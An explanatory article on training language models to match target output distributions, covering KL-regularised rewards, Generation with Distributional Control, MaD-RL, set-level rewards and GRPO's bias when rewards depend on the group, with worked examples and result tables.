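Narrowing is less of a problem when people want one good answer, such as a translation. But the model may also narrow in ways unrelated to quality, such as always solving problems in the same language.

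Developers usually limit the narrowing by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak shows that the best model then gives each text a probability proportional to:

original probability × e^(reward/β)

β is the weight on the penalty. If biographies of women get a reward of 1 and those of men get 0, the formula multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by e^(1/β). The original odds are 0.074/0.926, or about 0.08. An even split means odds of 1, so the multiplier has to be about 12.5, which requires a β of about 0.40.

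A pointwise reward can therefore produce an even split, but only if someone chooses exactly the right penalty for that model. The reward itself doesn't include the 50% target. If the original model had written about women 40% of the time, the same reward and penalty would have raised the share to 89%.

### The closest model that meets the target

Khalifa and colleagues set the target first and calculated the multiplier from it. Their method, Generation with Distributional Control, uses a feature φ for each goal, such as one that equals 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other. A moment constraint then sets the feature's average over everything the model writes. An average of 1 is a pointwise constraint, because every text must have the feature. With an average of 0.5, half the biographies must be about women, which is a distributional constraint because it applies to the whole set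 of outputs.

Many models satisfy the second constraint, including one that endlessly alternates between two biographies. The method picks the one closest to the original model, so that the writing stays fluent and varied. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every text the same probability. If *a*(*x*) is the original probability of text *x* and *p*(*x*) the new one, the divergence is:

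D(*p*, *a*) = sum over all texts *x* of *p*(*x*) × ln(*p*(*x*)/*a*(*x*))

There is only one closest model, and with a single yes-or-no feature and a target between 0 and 1 it has the form:

*p*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) × e^(λφ(*x*)) / *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the biographies, the multiplier e^λ is 12.5, so λ is about 2.5. Every biography of a woman becomes 6.8 times as likely as before, and every biography of a man becomes 0.54 times as likely. The mix of professions, countries and writing styles among the women stays the same.

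This formula gives the probability of a complete text, but a language model writes one word at a time. The method therefore trains a second model to imitate the formula:

1. Draw 20,000 texts from the original model and record which have the feature.
2. Find the λ that brings the weighted share to the target.
3. Draw new texts from a sampling model, which is at first the original one. Make each text more likely in the trained model, by an amount proportional to its score under the formula divided by its probability under the sampling model.
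4. Whenever the trained model gets closer to the formula than the sampling model is, use it as the new sampling model.

Khalifa and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that had been further trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They set a target for the share of biographies about women and, in a separate run, four targets for professions at once.

| Subject of the biography | Before | Target | After |
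|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sport | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

All the shares moved toward their targets, but the largest increases fell well short of them. The method can also combine a requirement for every biography with a target for the whole set. When every biography had to be about a scientist and half had to be about women, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

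The formula meets the targets, so the shortfall comes from the imitation. A developer can correct it by discarding some of the texts. With the original model, keeping every biography of a woman and 8% of the others would give an even split but discard 85% of the output. With the trained model, the developer could keep 58% of the others and discard only 27% of the output. In *disco*, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) tested such a filter in a software toolkit for these methods, with the goal that every text contain the word "amazing". After training, 57% of texts did, and a filter that kept a tenth of the texts raised this to 100%.

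A filter can't correct the mistakes of the detector it relies on. Khalifa and colleagues judged whether a biography was about a woman by the share of its personal pronouns that were female. One generated biography described an "american actress" and then referred to her as "he". A target based on pronouns directly controls only the pronouns, and it affects who the biographies are about indirectly.

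### An average that every output could meet

An average of 0.5 forces a model to vary its outputs only if the feature is yes-or-no. No biography can score 0.5 on such a feature, so half must score 1 and half 0. With a graded feature, such as the share of pronouns that are female, every biography could score 0.5, and a model could meet the target by using "he" and "she" equally often in each one.

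Kruszewski and colleagues used graded features to change a chatbot's personality. A classifier scored its replies from 0 to 1 on four traits, including extraversion, and the target was an average of 0.8 on each. The chatbot could meet the extraversion target if every reply were fairly extraverted, or if 80% were extremely extraverted and 20% not at all. After training, the averages were between 0.56 and 0.69, but they don't measure how much the replies differed.

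Staying close to the original model offers some protection, because if the original mostly wrote biographies with only "he" or only "she", the closest model that meets the target will too. A developer who wants to guarantee variety can also require the squared scores to average 0.5. Any score strictly between 0 and 1 is larger than its square, so both averages can be 0.5 only if every score is 0 or 1.

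### Rewarding whatever is scarce

Later methods put the target into the reward. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) describe one developed at Meta in *MaD-RL*. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. Software sorts the answers into categories, counts them, and rewards those in categories that fall short of their target shares.

Suppose the target is half women and a group of 16 biographies has 12 men and 4 women. The simplest reward for a biography is the target share for its subject's gender minus that gender's actual share in the group. Each biography of a man gets 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and each biography of a woman gets 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. In a group with eight of each, every biography gets 0. With more than eight women, biographies of women get a negative reward. Each biography gets its own score, but that score depends on the rest of the group, so the share of women can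 settle around half.

This reward comes from minimizing the squared error between the actual and target shares. Kulkarni and colleagues compared it with rewards from three other measures of mismatch: the KL divergence in each direction and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The table shows all four rewards for the example and for a group with only one woman.

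| Measure | Reward | Each man (12 of 16) | Each woman (4 of 16) | A lone woman (1 of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | target − share | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.44 |
| Forward KL | target/share − 1 | −0.33 | +1.00 | +7.00 |
| Reverse KL | ln(target/share) | −0.41 | +0.69 | +2.08 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ ln((target + share)/(2 × share)) | −0.09 | +0.20 | +0.75 |

The squared-error reward can never exceed the target share, however rare a category becomes, while the other three rewards keep growing. For the only biography about a woman, the forward KL reward is 16 times the squared-error reward.

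MaD-RL passes these rewards to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. With two categories and no other reward, all four measures then have the same effect, because the adjusted rewards depend only on which category is scarce and how many answers fall in each. The choice of measure matters when there are more categories or when training also rewards correct answers.

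None of the four can reward a category that is missing from the group. The original biography model would write no biographies of women in about 29% of groups of 16. If the share of women fell to 1%, none would appear in 85% of groups, and the model would rarely receive a signal to write about them.

### Mathematics in five languages

Kulkarni and colleagues tested MaD-RL on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, which had to solve school and competition mathematics problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and write programs in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The original model used English and Python almost every time, so they first trained it on examples in all the languages until its answers were spread fairly evenly across them.

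They then compared MaD-RL with training that rewarded only correct answers, using two targets. The first target gave each language a fifth of the answers. The second excluded the first two languages on each list and divided the answers equally among the other three. In the table, mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the second target, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming |
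|---|---|---|---|
| Language favoured by correctness-only training | Chinese | Spanish | Python |
| Accuracy with correctness-only training | 86.7% | 46.7% | 37.9% |
| Accuracy with MaD-RL | 80.2–84.0% | 38.1–45.4% | 31.7–35.2% |
| Mismatch with squared error | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| Mismatch with reverse KL | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Training only for correctness undid the even spread of languages, although nobody had asked for Chinese or Spanish. When the reward scores each answer separately, even a slight advantage in one language makes always using it the best policy. The favoured language differed between the two mathematics tests, so it may depend on small differences at the start.

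Every MaD-RL run with the even target stayed closer to it than any run trained only for correctness. Reverse KL matched the targets best in five of the six combinations of task and target. In a simpler test, where the model only had to name one of five things, such as an ocean, forward KL was best. Squared error was usually the worst in both settings.

MaD-RL's typical accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. Part of this drop is unavoidable if the model is better in some languages than in others. Before reinforcement learning, 46.5% of its C++ programs and 15.1% of its Go programs were correct. At those rates, moving a fifth of all answers from C++ to Go would lower accuracy by about 6 points. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, MaD-RL's accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher.

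In some runs, a language that should have had a substantial share fell below 2%, even though all five languages were represented at the start. Once every answer in a group is in the same language, they all get the same reward for variety, and GRPO cancels that reward when it subtracts the group's average.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

GAPO, a 2025 method, gives the same reward as MaD-RL's squared-error version when the target is an equal share for every category. Arabi and colleagues object that GAPO's estimate of each share is biased, because the group used to score an answer includes that answer. If a quarter of a model's biographies are about women, the group of 16 used to score a woman's biography will average about 30% women. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) applies the idea to fiction and counts how many stories in a group share a genre,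 style or tone.

Other methods score whole sets of outputs. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) defines set reinforcement learning as training for goals that no fixed score for single outputs can express. Its method draws several answers, forms many smaller sets from them, and credits each answer by how well the sets containing it score compared with the average set.

In a set of four biographies, three of men and one of a woman, each pair scores 1 if it includes both genders and 0 otherwise. Three of the six pairs score 1, so the average is 0.5. All three pairs that include the woman score 1, so her biography's credit is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Only one of each man's three pairs scores 1, so his biography's credit is 1/3 − 0.5 ≈ −0.17.

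Orney and colleagues use this to make models try different ways of solving problems. They multiply the average correctness of a set of answers by the variety of strategies in it, so a wrong answer can be rewarded for using a new strategy. On mathematics tests, their method raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct by up to 20%. *SetPO* (2026) also trains models to reason in varied ways, and rewards each answer according to how much variety it adds to its set.

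Scoring biographies in sets can distort a target for the whole population, because each set is penalized for missing it. Suppose the target is 30% women, and the penalty for each pair of biographies is the squared difference between its share of women and 30%. The penalty is 0.09 for two men, 0.04 for a mixed pair and 0.49 for two women. Because pairs of women are penalized so heavily, the average penalty is lowest when only 10% of biographies are about women. With sets of 16, it is lowest at 28.7%, much closer to the target.

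Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO's subtraction also changes the goal whenever rewards depend on the group. With an ordinary reward, one answer has no effect on the others' scores, so subtracting the average only reduces random noise. With a reward for variety, an unusual answer also raises the others' scores, which raises the average subtracted from its own. In a group of two, two different answers get the same bonus, so subtracting the average leaves both with 0, as if they had been identical.

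In larger groups, GRPO keeps part of the bonus for variety: a third of its proper weight with four answers and three sevenths with eight. Applying the same mathematics to MaD-RL's squared-error reward, without the division by the spread, shows how much a target can shift. In groups of *G* answers with two categories, a target share *t* turns into:

(*Gt* − 1)/(*G* − 2)

For a target of 70%, this gives 90% with groups of four answers and 73% with groups of 16. A target of 50% stays at 50% for any group larger than two, so an experiment on an even split would not reveal the problem.

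Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, where the target for each question was the real distribution of people's answers. GRPO with two answers per question made a nine-billion-parameter model choose the majority's answer almost every time. This training raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, lowered the error to 0.08 by crediting each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's average reward.

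Sometimes each person needs the whole range of answers. If a patient's symptoms suggest either appendicitis or a kidney stone, a doctor gains little from a model that names appendicitis to 60% of doctors and a kidney stone to the rest. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list three possible diagnoses in one answer (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*). The lists contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. However, the first diagnosis listed was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer.

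### The same mix for every prompt

All of MaD-RL's experiments use one target for every prompt. With the even target, a fifth of the answers to each mathematics problem should be in Hindi. That works in a test where no prompt names a language, but someone who asks a question in French probably wants an answer in French. The program that grades the mathematics checks only the final result, so it would accept an answer in Hindi.

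If a text generator aimed for half women on every prompt, half of its biographies of popes would be about women. Google's image generator made a similar mistake. The outputs vary, but the rule is still uniform because every prompt gets the same mix.

A reward for correctness can prevent the model from turning popes into women to meet the target, if it checks gender. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.55 and the squared-error reward for variety has a weight of 0.45. Making a pope a woman then loses 0.55 and gains at most 0.45, so the model will keep popes male. But the checker has to mark a female pope as an error, and many requests have no automatic checker.

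Another solution is to apply the target to all prompts together. Kruszewski and colleagues extended Generation with Distributional Control to do this, constraining the average over all prompts with a single λ. For example, if users ask equally often for biographies of a pope, a nun, a scientist and an engineer, the target applies to the average across all four prompts.

| Request | Women originally | Target of 50% for each prompt | Target of 50% overall, one multiplier |
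|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Nun | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Scientist | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Engineer | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 32.5% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows the result of multiplying the odds that a biography is about a woman by 6 for every prompt. This changes the results for open requests a lot, but not those for popes and nuns, because the original model always made popes men and nuns women.

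This method relies on the original model's knowledge. If the model wrongly gave a pope a 1% chance of being a woman, the multiplier would raise that to 5.7%. Meeting the overall target also doesn't show whether it is sensible for women to make up 60% of scientists and 40% of engineers.

Kulkarni and colleagues describe a version of MaD-RL that counts categories across a batch of prompts. That would stop forcing the same mix on each prompt, but a batch in which every scientist was a woman and every engineer a man could meet the target just as well. Something else in the training, such as a correctness reward or a penalty for diverging from the original model, has to determine which prompts' outputs change.

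### Choosing a target for each prompt

The mathematics of MaD-RL allows a different target for each prompt, so the developer only has to replace one number with a list. Filling in the list is harder, because someone has to recognize which prompts leave an attribute open and decide what the share should be for each of them.

The evidence for a target depends on the prompt. For a biography of a real person, the historical record shows the person's gender, so the right share is 0% or 100%. For questions about public opinion, surveys can supply the shares, as they did for Gao and colleagues. Arabi and colleagues instead trained a model to follow the distribution it states. This took one to three hours on one graphics processor, and the improvement carried over to kinds of distribution that were not in the training. However, a model that states the right odds for drawing a ball from an urn may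 still be wrong about what people believe.

An invented scientist has no correct gender to look up. About 18.6% of the biographies on English Wikipedia are of women, compared with 7.4% of those from the model that Khalifa and colleagues started with, so the model exaggerated the imbalance in its source. A target of 18.6%, which suits a tool for imitating Wikipedia, would remove the exaggeration with a multiplier of only 2.9. A target of 50%, which suits a tool for writing fiction or school exercises, would also correct for the imbalance in whom Wikipedia covers.

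Kruszewski and colleagues leave the choice of features and targets to whoever uses their toolkit. In a product, that would usually be the developer, although a user who asks for a story about a female scientist has already chosen the character's gender. A company could publish its default targets so that people could dispute them. Users would otherwise struggle to discover the targets, since most ask for something once and never see the distribution of outputs.

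Training also takes more work when each prompt has its own target. The model has to answer each prompt many times to give a usable estimate of the share of biographies about women, and it has to learn the right mix for prompts it has never seen. Developers could reduce the work by sorting prompts into types and setting a target for each type, though any prompt they put in the wrong type would get the wrong mix.

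### Matching shares and helping the right people

These methods need only repeated samples and a way to label them, so they can work on more than text. Researchers have used a reward for whole sets of pictures to make an image generator's output more varied. The same approach could train agents to choose one of two roads 60% of the time, which models often fail to do when prompted.

They are much less suitable for decisions about people. Suppose a hospital can scan 20% of its 1,000 patients, and 200 patients need a scan. A warning symptom appears in 90% of those who need a scan and 10% of those who don't, so 260 patients have the symptom.

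| Policy | Scans | Patients who need a scan and get one |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient a 20% chance | 200 | 40 |
| Choose 200 of the 260 with the symptom | 200 | 138 |
| Choose exactly those who need it | 200 | 200 |
| Choose 200 who don't need it | 200 | 0 |

All four policies scan the right share of patients, so a reward that compares only the overall share with the target gives them all the same score. Setting the same target for each patient is worse because it leads to the lottery in the first row, where a patient with the symptom has the same 20% chance of a scan as a patient without it.

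To do better, the hospital has to give the model information about each patient and reward it for scanning those who benefit. The hospital can then subtract the same penalty from the reward for each scan, raising the penalty until the number of scans across all patients falls to 200. The model would scan a patient only if the expected benefit exceeded the penalty.

In this example, using the symptom alone raises the hospital's useful scans from 40 to 138. Reaching the other 62 patients would require a better test, because changing the reward can't help the model distinguish patients whose inputs are identical.
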